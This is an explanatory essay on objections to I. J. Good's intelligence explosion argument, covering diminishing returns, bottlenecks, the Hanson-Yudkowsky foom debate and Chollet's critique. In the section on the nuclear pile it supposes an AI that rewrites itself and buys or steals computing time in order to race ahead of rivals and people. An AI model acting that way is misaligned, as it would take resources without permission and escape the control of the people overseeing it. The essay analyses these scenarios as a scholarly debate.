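# Objections to I. J. Good's Intelligence Explosion: Bottlenecks and Diminishing Returns

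## What did Good argue, and what does his argument take for granted?

An intelligence explosion is a hypothetical process in which machine intelligence grows ever faster because each generation of machines designs a better one, until it far exceeds human intelligence. This feedback is called recursive self-improvement. The British statistician I. J. Good made the classic argument for an intelligence explosion in 1965. He held that one would "unquestionably" follow once a machine could outdo people at every intellectual activity, a certainty critics have disputed ever since. The economist Robin Hanson replied in 2008 that improvement is spread across a whole economy. In 2017 the AI researcher François Chollet denied that intelligence is a quantity a mind can raise on its own. Other critics accept the feedback but expect it to slow, either because of diminishing returns (each unit of effort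 yields less improvement than the last) or because of a bottleneck (a necessary input or step that has not sped up and so limits the whole process).

Good (1916–2009) was a statistician on Alan Turing's code-breaking team during the Second World War. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2013) counts him among the first advocates of Bayesian statistics, which treats probability as a degree of belief, and notes that he also worked with Turing on early computer designs. Good's argument takes up a few lines near the start of a long paper, *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965). Most of the paper is about how a brain might store memories and meanings, because Good expected the first ultraintelligent machine to contain a vast artificial neural network.

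### The 1965 passage

Good's reasoning has four steps:

1. An ultraintelligent machine is one that "can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever".
2. Designing machines is one of those intellectual activities.
3. An ultraintelligent machine could therefore design even better machines.
4. An intelligence explosion would then unquestionably follow, and human intelligence would fall far behind.

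If a machine can design better than people do, it doesn't necessarily follow that it can design something better than itself. The philosopher David Chalmers fills this small gap in *The Singularity* (2010). He argues that if the machine is a better designer than people are, it can produce a machine more intelligent than any that people can produce. Since people produced the first machine, it can design something more intelligent than itself, and the same reasoning applies to its successor.

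Good also called the first ultraintelligent machine the last invention people need ever make, provided it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Later writers often leave out this condition. Chalmers and Yudkowsky both end their quotations just before it, and Good himself dropped it when he repeated the remark in his conclusions. The condition matters a good deal for whether people could safely stop inventing, but it doesn't affect whether the machines would keep improving, which is the point in dispute here.

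### One number, growing without limit?

A common objection to the argument is that it treats intelligence as a single number that can rise forever. The computer scientist Ernest Davis made this objection to the philosopher Nick Bostrom, a later defender of the intelligence explosion, who he said viewed intelligence as a "potentially infinite quantity with a well-defined, one-dimensional value". Good does not claim that intelligence is potentially infinite, and neither does Bostrom, as *Davis on AI capability and motivation*, a reply from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), points out.

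Good's definition also doesn't require intelligence to be a single number. A machine that beats every person at chess, translation, mathematical proof and machine design is ahead of them however one weights those activities. One can therefore accept the definition and still agree with a recent paper, *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*. *Strange Intelligence* describes general intelligence as the ability to achieve many kinds of goals in many environments, and holds that any way of reducing it to one quantity is arbitrary. Good's own paper uses a similar kind of ordering elsewhere, treating probabilities as only partially ordered, so that some pairs cannot be ranked.

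Good needs the second machine to be better than the first, but his definition gives no way to tell whether a machine that gains at proof and loses at translation is better. The philosopher David Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, accordingly thinks that Good's claim makes most sense if there is one unambiguous general intelligence and machines can have it. A remark in Good's paper supports this reading. B. V. Bowden had said on British television in 1962 that there was no point in building a machine as intelligent as a man, since it is easier to make human brains the usual way. Good answered that if engineers could build such a machine, it was fairly probable that they could build an ultraintelligent one "at double the cost". He seems to be treating intelligence as a quantity that one can buy more of. So the charge that Good assumes a single scale of intelligence has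 some force, at least from the second machine on, but the charge that he assumes growth without limit has none.

The rest of the paper contains several limits. Good thought that intelligence requires a long attention span, which he put at about twenty successive units of thought for humans. A machine might do somewhat better, but for a given cost of equipment the useful span must have a limit, because beyond some level of complexity the brain would be too small to handle the relations between its concepts. He also expected hardware and good design to substitute for each other, so that a well-designed machine with a billion components might do as well as a carelessly designed one with ten trillion. People still disagree about how far better design can make up for a shortage of equipment. Good raised an early form of this question, but only about the first machine.

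He also worried about money and experiments. Simulating every neuron of a brain might cost a hundred billion dollars, at ten dollars per artificial neuron. Good used an estimate that the economist J. M. Keynes had been worth at least 100,000 million pounds to the world. He valued an ultraintelligent machine at a million times that, but doubted that anyone would spend more than a thousandth of Keynes's value to build it. He also warned that without advances in theory, the amount of experimentation "might be prohibitive". These are all obstacles to building the first machine, and Good did not ask whether its successors would face them too.

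Good said little about pace. He thought it more probable than not that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century, and that most of the struggle would lie in reaching the intelligence of an ape. He gave no growth rate for what came afterward. In reply to a science fiction story about a machine that refuses to design its own replacement, he described a machine improving itself "gradually", by acquiring new equipment.

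Good made a bolder claim in an earlier lecture at IBM, *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata* (1959). He said that once a good enough machine existed, at a cost of perhaps $100 million, it could design a better one, and an "explosion" would clearly occur. He predicted a very short transition from having no very good machine to having a great many exceedingly good ones. His reason, though, was that a mechanical brain would probably be of little use until it came near a critical size. Such a threshold would make the arrival of useful machines sudden even if each later redesign brought only a modest gain.

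### What the conclusion still needs

To get from better machines to an explosion, one has to add at least four assumptions that the 1965 passage leaves out:

- "Better" has a stable meaning across generations, so that one can say whether the tenth machine is ahead of the ninth, and roughly by how much.
- The gains do not shrink from one generation to the next, or shrink too slowly to matter.
- No other input holds the process back. Design needs equipment, energy, money and experiments as well as intelligence.
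- Generations are short. If each machine took a century to design its successor, people would fall behind in the end, but hardly in an explosion.

Chalmers says that his version of the argument assumes intelligence exists and can be compared between systems. He also offers a version without that assumption. If systems with more of some narrower ability, such as programming, can build systems with proportionately more of it, then that ability will explode, and so will any other ability that rises with it. This version removes general intelligence from the argument but adds a premise about which abilities rise together. Chalmers regards that as an open question, and he finds the link more plausible for the capacity to do science than for the capacity to be happy.

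Chalmers considers the assumption about gains the most crucial. He calls it the proportionality thesis, which holds that increases in intelligence always lead to proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems. Good's steps imply only that each machine can improve on the last, and leave open by how much. Chalmers notes that the thesis could fail because intelligence has an upper limit, because returns diminish, or because more intelligent systems need not be better designers. He still finds it plausible because small differences in ability among people seem to produce large differences in what they design. For example, Turing's abilities led to the computer, while an average person's led to nothing of importance. The example is not very strong, because it compares two designers at one moment in history, while the thesis concerns what happens when the same kind of improvement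 has to be found again and again. Thorstad thinks such growth assumptions lack the evidence they need.

Chalmers requires the thesis to hold only for some class of systems that people can start off, and only for enough generations to reach superintelligence. He defines a superintelligence as a system at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. If reaching that level took a hundredfold increase in intelligence, and each generation were 10 percent more intelligent than the last, 49 generations would be enough.

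Good says less about other inputs and about time. He grants that most feedback loops in nature die out for lack of resources such as energy, but replies that the expected energy supply would last for many generations of machines, which would probably find ways to exploit more. He expects the later steps to go faster than the first because the machines will run on hardware much faster than a brain. Faster hardware would speed up thinking, but it would do less to shorten the wait for a factory or an experiment.

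### Three ways the numbers could go

Suppose the first machine scores 100 on some agreed scale, its redesign adds 10 points, the next adds 5, the next 2.5, and so on, with each gain half the one before. Every machine in this series designs a better one, as Good's third step requires, but the gains never total more than 20 points, so no machine passes 120. If people score 90, the machines stay ahead of them, but never far ahead. Chalmers's illustration of diminishing returns uses gains of 10 percent, 5 percent, 2.5 percent and so on, which compound to a slightly higher ceiling of about 121.

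If every redesign adds 10 percent, the level doubles about every seven generations, or about every seven years if each generation takes a year. This is exponential growth, meaning the doubling time is constant.

Finally, the generations could shorten in proportion to the machines' capability. A machine that is 10 percent more capable finishes its design work 10 percent faster, so if the first redesign takes a year, the second takes about eleven months and the third about ten. Any number of redesigns takes less than eleven years in total. After *t* years the level is 1,100 / (11 − *t*), which doubles after five and a half years and doubles again less than three years later. This is hyperbolic growth, in which the doubling time keeps shrinking and the curve goes to infinity at a finite date, here year 11.

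| Redesigns completed | Level if gains halve | Level if each adds 10% | Years, at one year each | Years, if generations shorten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 110 | 110 | 1 | 1.0 |
| 2 | 115 | 121 | 2 | 1.9 |
| 5 | 119.4 | 161 | 5 | 4.2 |
| 10 | 119.98 | 259 | 10 | 6.8 |
| 50 | just under 120 | 11,739 | 50 | 10.9 |

Small changes in the assumptions move a series from one pattern to another. If the gains shrink as 10, 10/2, 10/3, 10/4 and so on, the total still grows without bound, but it takes more than 12,000 redesigns to get from 100 to 200. A bottleneck changes the curve differently. If every generation spends six months building equipment, and greater intelligence does nothing to shorten that time, no generation can take less than half a year. The hyperbolic curve then settles into an exponential one that doubles about every three and a half years, which is still fast but no longer reaches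 infinity at a finite date.

Whether gains shrink also depends partly on what "better" means and the scale used to measure it. Chalmers observes that for almost any measure on which the argument succeeds, there is a rescaled one, perhaps logarithmic, on which it fails. On a logarithmic scale, the steady gains of 10 percent become equal steps, so progress doesn't accelerate. He therefore admits only measures that fit our intuitive sense of how far apart two minds are.

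Good did not commit himself to any of these curves. Given time, steady exponential growth would be enough for machines to leave people far behind. Thorstad argues against a stronger claim, that growth will keep accelerating until machines are orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. He points out that exponential growth can be slow. At 2 percent a year, a thousandfold increase takes almost 350 years, so he thinks most authors have something faster in mind. In a hyperbolic model that he takes from Bostrom, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, grows a thousandfold in 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18 months. Nobody expects intelligence to become infinite. Chalmers accepts that physics rules this out, and argues only that intelligence might keep growing until it reaches physical limits far above the human level. But growth can stop being hyperbolic long before it reaches such limits.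 Thorstad cites a well-known model from 1960 which implied that continued hyperbolic growth would make the world's population infinite by 2026.

Good's claim that there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion therefore depends on numbers he did not supply. Yudkowsky, who defends the idea, conceded this in 2013 when he recast the question as one about rates of return, meaning how much further improvement a mind gains by using its abilities to improve itself.

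## Would one machine race ahead, or would the whole economy speed up?

Even if rates of return are high, one machine might improve so fast that it leaves everyone else behind, or thousands of firms and laboratories might improve together by copying and buying from one another. The first outcome is called "foom", or hard takeoff, in which one AI system goes from modest to overwhelming ability in a very short time, mostly by its own efforts. Hanson argued for the second in a long exchange of blog posts with Yudkowsky in late 2008. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects the posts, along with guest contributions and the transcript of a face-to-face debate from 2011. Hanson put the chance of foom at under 1 percent for an AI that people program by hand, and thought that Yudkowsky put it above 10 percent.

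Hanson expected growth to become much faster. He sees history as long stretches of steady growth, broken by a few sudden jumps to a faster rate with the arrival of animal brains, humans, farming and industry. He estimates the size of the next jump from the pattern of past ones. Yudkowsky cites a 1998 paper in which Hanson forecast a world economy that doubles in between a month and a year. Hanson shortened this to between a week and a month in a 2008 post. An economy growing at 3.5 percent a year takes about twenty years to double. One that doubled every month would grow about 4,000-fold in a year. Hanson gave a chance of between a quarter and a half that the historical series would not continue roughly as before.

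### UberTool and Douglas Engelbart

Hanson asks readers to imagine being venture capitalists looking at a business plan from a company called UberTool. Some tools help people make other tools, sometimes in a circle where A improves B, B improves C, and C improves A. If the circle is short and each link is strong, the whole set can improve quickly. UberTool has found a promising set and plans to spend millions on round after round of improvement, keeping the main results to itself until its costs are low enough to dominate most industries. Hanson asks what would convince an investor that this plan had even a tiny chance. He notes that such bursts of mutual improvement usually run out quickly, and he counts no more than three in human history that substantially changed the growth rate of the world economy.

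Hanson's real example is Douglas Engelbart, the computer pioneer who invented the mouse. In 1962 Engelbart proposed using computers to build tools that would help his team build better tools. He then led a skilled team that pursued the idea for years, and in 1968 they showed a thousand computer professionals the mouse, video conferencing, email and hypertext. Engelbart never suggested that his team might take over the world, but Hanson thinks it had about as good a start as an UberTool could have. The team lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and broke up. Its tools do not seem to have made it radically more productive, even at improving those tools.

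Hanson doubts that a few missing ideas explain the failure. He thinks Engelbart would have gained little from traveling forward in time to see a demonstration of modern software. Most tools also need "thousands of small insights", which usually build up across a large community of makers and users. No single team can supply them all, so a team that closes itself off gives up most of its progress.

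Hanson also argues that the size of the leader's advantage depends partly on whether a few crucial choices or many small ones determine quality, and on how easily rivals can learn what the leader is doing. The first farmers and the first industrialists had much smaller leads over their neighbors than humans had over other animals, which Hanson attributes mainly to information leaking more easily.

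Hanson applied the same reasoning to emulations, computer simulations of scanned human brains, which he expected to arrive before hand-coded AI. Once news of a working emulation got out, investors would pour money into the race, and he could not see how the leading project could be much more than a year ahead. The leader might make trillions, or its home country might dominate the world as Britain once did. Carl Shulman, a guest contributor, objected that a project could copy one loyal and capable person millions of times, creating a workforce with shared aims and far better secrecy than any human organization. Hanson answered that twins fight and ideologues split into factions. Neither had evidence about how copies of one mind would behave, but a team of machines could be copied, unlike Engelbart's team.

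### Which past cases count?

Much of the debate was about method. Hanson relied on ideas about economic growth that thousands of researchers had tried out on many cases. Yudkowsky relied on his own account of optimization, the ability to find rare good designs among a vast number of possible ones. Hanson wanted to see that account tested on the past before relying on it to predict the future.

Hanson tested Yudkowsky's suggestion that history speeds up most when something changes the process of improvement itself, as sexual reproduction did for evolution and as writing and science did for human thought. If that were right, the largest jumps in growth should coincide with such changes, but Hanson found a poor match. Of five dramatic events in the fossil record, perhaps two were changes of this kind. Farming and industry seemed to raise growth by about as much as the arrival of humans had.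 He also found it implausible that writing caused farming, since few people could write and what they wrote did not help farmers much.

Yudkowsky replied that growth in population or output is a bad measure of how fast designs improve. If a new kind of wolf used 10 percent more energy and hunted 20 percent better, the number of wolves would fall. He claimed only loose, qualitative conclusions, such as that if engineers' minds ran a million times faster, computer chips ought to improve faster than they do now, whatever the historical trend. That is hard to deny, but it doesn't give a doubling time or show whether one group of engineers would outrun the others. Hanson's complaint that the theory was too loosely connected to data was fair, and Yudkowsky wrote his later report partly to address it.

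### Engelbart could not rewrite his brain

Yudkowsky's answer to the Engelbart example was that the feedback loop was too weak. A word processor makes it easier to cut and paste, but most of the work of writing happens in parts of the brain that Engelbart's software couldn't affect. If Engelbart overestimated the share of effort spent on using the typewriter by a factor of ten, an expected gain of 20 percent would shrink to 2 percent. The gain also has to lead to further gains. A compiler, the program that turns source code into machine instructions, might make itself 50 percent faster by compiling its own code, but it can do this only once.

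Dependence on the outside world weakens the loop further. If a team produces only 1 percent of the progress it uses, a 50 percent boost to its own work raises its overall rate of progress by just 0.5 percent. Yudkowsky therefore agreed that an UberTool company would have failed in Engelbart's day. A machine would be less constrained if it could take over more and more of the intellectual work now done by outsiders. Both men accept that a team that depends on everyone else cannot pull far ahead, so their disagreement is largely about whether an AI could end that dependence.

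Yudkowsky used human evolution as an example of one group pulling ahead. His post *Surprised by Brains* (2008) is a dialogue between two observers who have never seen intelligence and are arguing about what early humans might do. The skeptic asks why chimpanzees, which share 95 percent of their genes with humans, would not join the new economy of ideas. He adds that, by David Ricardo's principle of comparative advantage, even a party that is worse at everything can gain from trade. The believer replies that explaining an idea to a chimpanzee would take more effort than the chimpanzee's contributions could ever justify. Humans did leave the other primates behind without trading with them.

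Hanson replied that useful genes rarely cross between species, so chimpanzees had no way to pick up what made human brains better. Humans, however, spread innovations by talking and imitating each other, and he asked why an AI's discoveries would not spread to other AIs in the same way. Yudkowsky answered that even if AIs traded improvements among themselves, a person could not install a better algorithm in their own cortex. This is a strong point about the gap between machines and people, but Hanson had asked about the gap between one machine and the rest. The chimpanzee comparison supports the idea that humans could fall behind a whole population of AIs at least as well as it supports the idea that one AI would race ahead of the others.

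### The nuclear pile

Yudkowsky gave a fuller answer in his 2013 report, where he calls the rates of return on self-improvement "returns on cognitive reinvestment". He begins with the first artificial nuclear chain reaction, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago in December 1942. A neutron splits a uranium atom, the atom releases more neutrons, and some of those split further atoms. Each neutron yields *k* new neutrons on average, so the reaction dies out if *k* is below 1 and grows exponentially if *k* is above 1.

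In Fermi's pile *k* was 1.0006 and the reaction doubled every two minutes, while in a nuclear explosion *k* may be about 2.3. The pile's reaction was slow only because about 0.6 percent of the neutrons come out late, from the decay of fission products. If the prompt neutrons, which come out immediately, had given the same *k* on their own, the reaction would have doubled every tenth of a second. The pace therefore depends on how long each round takes as well as on *k*. Yudkowsky says he is not arguing by analogy and that uranium is just a simple process to start from.

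He then describes three cases for machine intelligence.

With *k* below 1, there is an "intelligence fizzle". Each further gain in performance takes exponentially more work, so *w* units of work return only log(*w*). With natural logarithms, 1,000 units of work return 6.908. Adding that to the original work gives 1,006.908 units, which return 6.915. Reinvesting again changes the return by less than 0.001. Even a million units of work return only 13.816, twice as much as a thousand. The returns also level off if each one multiplies the original 1,000 units instead of being added to them. The series then runs 6.908, 8.840, 9.087 and so on, approaching about 9.118.

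With *k* slightly above 1, the result is an "intelligence combustion", in which AIs gradually take over more of the world's mental work and growth speeds up across the whole economy. No single AI contributes more than a tiny share of the progress. Yudkowsky attributes roughly this view to Hanson, but notes that Hanson had not confirmed it.

If *k* is far above 1 and rounds are short, the result is an "intelligence explosion" in Yudkowsky's stricter sense. The first AI to reach this point rewrites its own software and buys or steals time on existing computers, so it doesn't have to wait for new chip factories. By the time these quick gains run out, it is intelligent enough to develop new technology and build better hardware.

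The value of *k* alone leaves out some of what is in dispute. Any constant *k* above 1 gives exponential growth, so combustion and explosion differ in speed rather than in the type of curve. The value also does not specify whether it describes one AI or a whole economy. A world economy of AIs could have a high *k* even if every AI in it, taken alone, had a *k* below 1, just as a large pile of uranium bricks can sustain a reaction that a single brick cannot.

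### What hominid brains show

Yudkowsky's main evidence against the fizzle comes from the evolution of human ancestors. Human brains are about four times the size of chimpanzee brains and use about 20 percent of the body's energy. Suppose a mutation lets the brain do the same work with 19 percent. If extra thinking brought little further benefit, evolution should have made brains smaller to save energy, but human ancestors' brains grew. Yudkowsky concludes that better brain "algorithms" must have made additional brain tissue more valuable. Economists call a similar effect the Jevons paradox. When lighting becomes more efficient, for example, people may buy so much more of it that they spend more on lighting in total.

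He adds that the later stages do not seem to have been much harder for evolution than the earlier ones. Getting from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* did not take ten times as long as getting from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*, though he calls this comparison "incredibly oversimplified". Natural selection was also a fairly steady outside pressure, and no hominid could use its intelligence to redesign the next one. An AI could, so he expects its growth to be faster.

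The argument is evidence against one simple version of the fizzle, in which every linear gain in intelligence requires exponentially more hardware. It is much weaker evidence about how large the returns are. Most of the difference between humans and chimpanzees probably comes from how their brains work rather than from brain size, so comparing them doesn't show how much intelligence a fourfold increase in hardware would add. In *New report*, his announcement of the paper, Yudkowsky warned against treating brain growth as direct evidence of how intelligence scales with hardware. Difficult births may have limited head size. Reproductive success doesn't measure intelligence either; the mathematician John von Neumann, Yudkowsky's example of extreme intelligence, had one child.

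Yudkowsky discusses a larger difficulty at length. Humans may have gone to the Moon because they can talk and write, and so build on one another's ideas, rather than because each human is much more intelligent than a chimpanzee. If so, much of the gain came from crossing a threshold, which can happen only once. Yudkowsky replies that humans may have barely crossed it. AIs might copy whole skills from one another instead of having to explain them, as people do. But faster copying would also help AIs that had fallen behind catch up, which is closer to Hanson's picture than to foom.

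### When does a lead grow?

Even if knowledge brings increasing returns, the country with the most knowledge doesn't pull further and further ahead. Yudkowsky explains this the same way Hanson does, by arguing that knowledge crosses borders. When he wrote, China was growing at about 8 percent a year and Australia at about 3 percent, because China could easily import what others had already worked out. He sets out two extreme scenarios for AI, which differ in several ways that need not go together.

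| | One project pulls ahead | Many projects speed up together |
|---|---|---|
| Leading projects | Few | Very many |
| AI designs | Too different to share improvements | Similar enough to trade them |
| Discoveries | Developers keep them secret | Developers sell or publish them |
| Main source of progress | The AI's changes to itself | The world economy and published research |
| Late breakthroughs | Turn a small lead into a huge one | Arrive in many places at about the same time |

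Yudkowsky leans toward the first column, mainly because he expects the returns to be very large. If some trick led to superintelligence five seconds after its discovery, a rival would be unlikely to find it within the same five seconds. Even with slower growth, a short delay can leave a large gap. Suppose one project follows the same path as another, seven days behind. If ability doubles every thirty days, the leader is 18 percent ahead, but if it doubles every day, the leader is 128 times as capable. Leaks would have to speed up along with everything else to keep the race close, and Hanson's historical cases do not show whether they would.

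Yudkowsky also shifted "significantly" toward taking the second column seriously, for two reasons. Chess programs had improved faster once programmers began to publish their code, and Hanson had argued that AI designs would become more alike. The scenario in that column may not be safe for people either, because AIs could trade improvements with one another while humans, who could not install them, fell behind.

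He proposed that each side write down its return curves, meaning how much output it expects from a given investment of computing power, research effort or intelligence, and then say which curves the historical record rules out. Each side should keep every curve that is consistent with the record, because picking only the best fit would imply more knowledge than anyone has. Someone who believes in the fizzle, for example, would have to explain how the same curve allowed hominid intelligence to grow without exponentially larger brains. This is much of what Hanson had asked for in 2008. But the report describes the method without doing most of the work, and economists began to estimate the curves only later.

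### How the dispute has fared

Neither man foresaw how AI would develop. Hanson had accepted the view of most older AI researchers that success without brain emulation was many decades away. Yudkowsky later admitted that deep learning, which trains large neural networks on data, had advanced faster and earlier than he had argued. Human researchers improved these systems with new methods and much more computing power, without the self-rewriting that Yudkowsky had stressed. This progress counts against Hanson's timing and weakens the idea that a machine must start improving itself before it can become highly capable.

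Events so far look more like Hanson's account, in which no single project outruns the rest. As of late 2026, several companies have models of broadly similar ability, and rivals tend to match a leader's advances within months. One way to catch up is distillation, in which a developer trains its model on the outputs of a stronger one. The developer needs enough of the stronger model's answers, but not its code or internal settings. Hanson had asked why one AI's innovations would not spread to others, and distillation is one way they can, though neither he nor Yudkowsky described it in those posts.

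This channel is limited because a follower can learn only from outputs it can get. A developer that used its strongest model solely for its own research, as UberTool planned to do with its tools, would give rivals much less to copy. The race has also been close so far while people still direct most AI research. A lead of a few months matters little at that pace, but it could matter a great deal if AI systems took over the research and their ability began to double every few days.

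## Is there a general intelligence that a machine could raise on its own?

Hanson and Yudkowsky disagreed about how widely improvements would spread, but both assumed that a machine's intelligence could keep rising. François Chollet, who created the popular neural-network library Keras, rejected that assumption in a November 2017 essay, "The impossibility of intelligence explosion". In his view, a mind's abilities depend on its body, upbringing and culture as much as on its brain, so improving the brain alone achieves little. Yudkowsky quoted and answered the essay almost line by line in MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017). He assessed only Chollet's arguments and did not try to make the whole case for an explosion.

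### No free lunch

Chollet writes that general intelligence does not exist, and cites the "no free lunch" theorem as proof. According to this theorem, no problem-solving method beats random chance when averaged over all possible problems.

For example, suppose someone sees the first two digits of a three-digit string of 0s and 1s and has to guess the third. Each pair of first digits begins two possible strings, one ending in 0 and the other in 1, so any guess is right for exactly one of them. Every rule for guessing is therefore right for four of the eight possible strings.

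| String | "Repeat the last digit" | "Always guess 1" |
|---|---|---|
| 000 | right | wrong |
| 001 | wrong | right |
| 010 | wrong | wrong |
| 011 | right | right |
| 100 | right | wrong |
| 101 | wrong | right |
| 110 | wrong | wrong |
| 111 | right | right |

This result depends on all eight strings being equally common. If 000 and 111 each turn up three times as often as each of the other six, "repeat the last digit" is right 8 times out of 12, while "always guess 1" is still right only half the time.

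The world is full of patterns, and some methods can detect many kinds of pattern that nobody specified in advance. Yudkowsky's example is Laplace's rule of succession, which applies to a coin of unknown bias. If every bias is equally likely initially, then after *M* heads and *N* tails the chance of heads on the next flip is (*M* + 1) / (*M* + *N* + 2). Before the first flip this is one half. After 150 heads and 75 tails it is 151/227, or about two thirds. After a thousand heads in a row it is 1,001/1,002, whereas someone who considered every possible sequence of flips equally likely would still say one half.

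Laplace's rule is more general than a rule that always gives heads a 73 percent chance. Even if 73 percent is correct, Laplace's rule does about as well after a couple of hundred flips, and it also works for coins with any other bias. But it misses patterns in the order of the flips. If the coin keeps landing heads, tails, tails, the rule's estimate for heads approaches one third, while a person soon knows what comes next. People are therefore more general than Laplace's rule. Solomonoff induction is more general still. It is an idealized method that considers every pattern a computer program could produce and favors the simplest, though no real computer could carry it out.

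In *Quickies*, a December 2017 blog post, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson called the theorem trivial and said that citing it to prove anything useful about the limits of AI was "not a promising sign". If the theorem ruled out machines much more general than people, it would also rule out people being more general than octopuses. It excludes only a mind that beats chance across all conceivable problems, and Good's argument does not require such a mind. This part of Chollet's case fails and gives no reason to expect even a slower explosion.

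### Octopuses, feral children and geniuses

Chollet's argument from biology is better. He doubts that a newborn human brain in an octopus's body would survive more than a few days, because human brains come with built-in expectations about hands, mouths and eyes. He adds that children who grow up in the wild can no longer learn language when they return to society. He compares improving a brain by itself to speeding up a factory's conveyor belt and expecting the whole production line to go faster.

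Yudkowsky grants that the part of the brain that controls movement may be this specialized, but people could probably learn to steer an octopus-shaped robot from a console, just as they learn to fly airplanes. He compares feral children's lost capacity for language to the brain's visual system, which develops poorly without visual input because that input was reliably present as humans evolved. Other people were reliably present too, so there was no selection pressure for brains that could develop without them. An engineer might still build a mind that could. Chollet's examples show that a mind needs some experience, but they don't establish whether it needs three decades or three days.

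In 2017, Google DeepMind built AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned the board game Go by playing against itself. Its predecessor, AlphaGo, had learned from a large collection of human games, but AlphaGo Zero started with none and became far better than any person within three days. Even the most gifted human could not reinvent the whole art of Go alone and then beat the masters. Go is an unusually easy case, though, because a program needs only computing time to play millions of practice games, and the rules determine who won. A machine can't learn what a new drug does to patients that way. The need for experience is therefore a good reason to expect slower progress wherever experience is slow to collect.

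Chollet also argued that if the brain mattered most, people with extremely high IQs would solve supposedly unsolvable problems and take over the world. Aaronson answered by naming von Neumann, Newton and Einstein. The computer scientist Boaz Barak was more sympathetic to Chollet. He agreed that people who changed history rarely did so through intelligence alone, and mentioned the sad story of the child prodigy William James Sidis.

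Neither side's examples prove much, because human brains are so alike. Einstein's brain was not a hundred times larger than other people's or ten thousand times faster. Yudkowsky adds a genetic argument. Suppose a new mental ability required ten genes, each of which half the population carried. Only about one person in a thousand would have all ten, too few for natural selection to favor the combination. Complex abilities must therefore consist mostly of parts that nearly everyone has. He had made a similar point in *My Childhood Role Model* (Yudkowsky 2008), which placed the "village idiot" and Einstein almost side by side on a scale of intelligence, with the chimpanzee far away. Even the cleverest chimpanzees have never built a rocket, but it would have been a mistake to conclude from this that humans couldn't.

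But the comparison with chimpanzees also supports Chollet. People had much the same brains 10,000 years ago, but he points out that they could not read or write and probably knew fewer than 5,000 words. To build rockets, humans needed both a better brain than a chimpanzee's and thousands of years of accumulated culture. This suggests that a better brain in an unchanged environment would gain less than one might hope, but not that it would gain nothing.

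### Does civilization design AI?

No human being has built a mind greater than their own. Chollet argues that if anyone builds superhuman AI, it will be civilization as a whole, meaning billions of brains together with their books, mathematics and computers. He thinks a future AI would be equally unable to build its successor alone. It would become one more tool in a process that has long been improving itself, and better brains would not fundamentally change that process. Hanson had made a related point about Engelbart's dependence on outsiders, but he expected the whole economy to grow much faster, while Chollet expected the pace to stay roughly the same.

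The argument requires that no single system can get much further on a problem than all of humanity has. Chess and Go programs are counterexamples, so Yudkowsky asks why designing AI would be an exception. He also thinks people are bad at pooling their brainpower. In Kasparov versus the World, the chess champion Garry Kasparov beat thousands of players who coordinated online under the lead of four chess masters. Kasparov had learned from the same chess tradition as his opponents, so the game doesn't show that a mind can do without what others have discovered. But an AI would not have to, because it could read the same books and papers as everyone else. It would depend on civilization only for what it could not find there or work out for itself.

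Chollet goes too far when he says that human brains were never a significant bottleneck in designing AI. Yudkowsky imagines speeding up AI researchers' brains a thousandfold while giving them access only to computers, with no new physics or biology experiments. He guesses that progress might go 50 times faster, but at most five times faster if today's researchers instead got computers a thousand times as fast. These are guesses, and the first assumes that other constraints would remove 95 percent of the possible gain. Even so, brains could hardly be irrelevant unless the thousandfold speedup made no difference.

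*Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026) reports an estimate by the evaluation organization METR that Anthropic's benchmark scores improved as much in one year as they previously would have in two. METR attributed about 80 percent of the speedup, with substantial uncertainty, to AI help with writing code. People and AI tools are improving AI together, as Chollet expected, but the tools have also made the process considerably faster. His third argument describes how people have developed AI so far, which doesn't show that a machine could never take over most of the work.

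### Is progress always linear?

Chollet's last argument is that feedback loops are common and do not explode. Better robots build better robots, larger empires can conquer more territory, and richer investors have more to invest. Eventually, some other part of the system becomes a bottleneck, or opponents push back. He concludes that such systems improve linearly, by about the same amount each year, or along an S-curve, which rises quickly and then levels off. He also denies that any complex real-world system can grow exponentially, following the equation *X*(*t* + 1) = *a* × *X*(*t*) with *a* greater than 1.

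Yudkowsky replies that world GDP, the total value of goods and services produced each year, refutes this. The economy did not run out of wheat in 1200 and stop growing. Every input it needed has either kept pace with growth or been replaced. Chollet's investor is another counterexample, since money that earns a steady rate of interest follows his equation exactly.

An S-curve would not rule out an explosion either. A quantity that starts at 1, doubles every year at first, and levels off at 1,000 still reaches 500 after about ten years. The objection depends on where the curve levels off, and Chollet gives no reason to think that this would happen near the human level.

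His main example is science. He thinks physics advanced about as much between 1950 and 2000 as between 1900 and 1950, that mathematics moves about as fast as it did in 1920, and that medicine has improved steadily for decades. Meanwhile, the resources going into research have grown exponentially. In a later interview, excerpted in AI Podcast Clips' *François Chollet*, he compares science to a market for discoveries. If progress falls behind what researchers expect, easier discoveries must still be available. That could explain why progress doesn't drop below its usual pace, but not why it never rises above it. He explains the upper limit with bottlenecks, such as the difficulty of communication among ever more researchers, and the longer training and narrower specialization that scientists need as knowledge accumulates.

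Barak disagrees about the facts. He thinks science has been accelerating, because researchers use its results to do more science. Quantum physics, for example, helps engineers build computers, which physicists then use for simulations. Yudkowsky broadly accepts Chollet's description of recent history. He mostly blames human bureaucracies, which he would not expect to hamper a single unified mind, and adds that physics may be running out of accessible discoveries. He offers no evidence in this reply that bureaucracy is the main cause. His answer about training is more convincing: every new scientist has to start from scratch, whereas one can copy a trained machine.

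The two measures in this dispute also conflict less than they seem to. GDP counts everything people pay for, so it can double because there are twice as many workers, even if no one gets better at solving problems. It also leaves out discoveries that people use for free. Chollet compares half-centuries by the importance of their discoveries, which has no unit, and ignores what those discoveries allow people to do. If each half-century of physics multiplied what engineers could build by ten, a historian might reasonably call every half-century equally impressive, and so call progress linear, while engineers' abilities grew exponentially.

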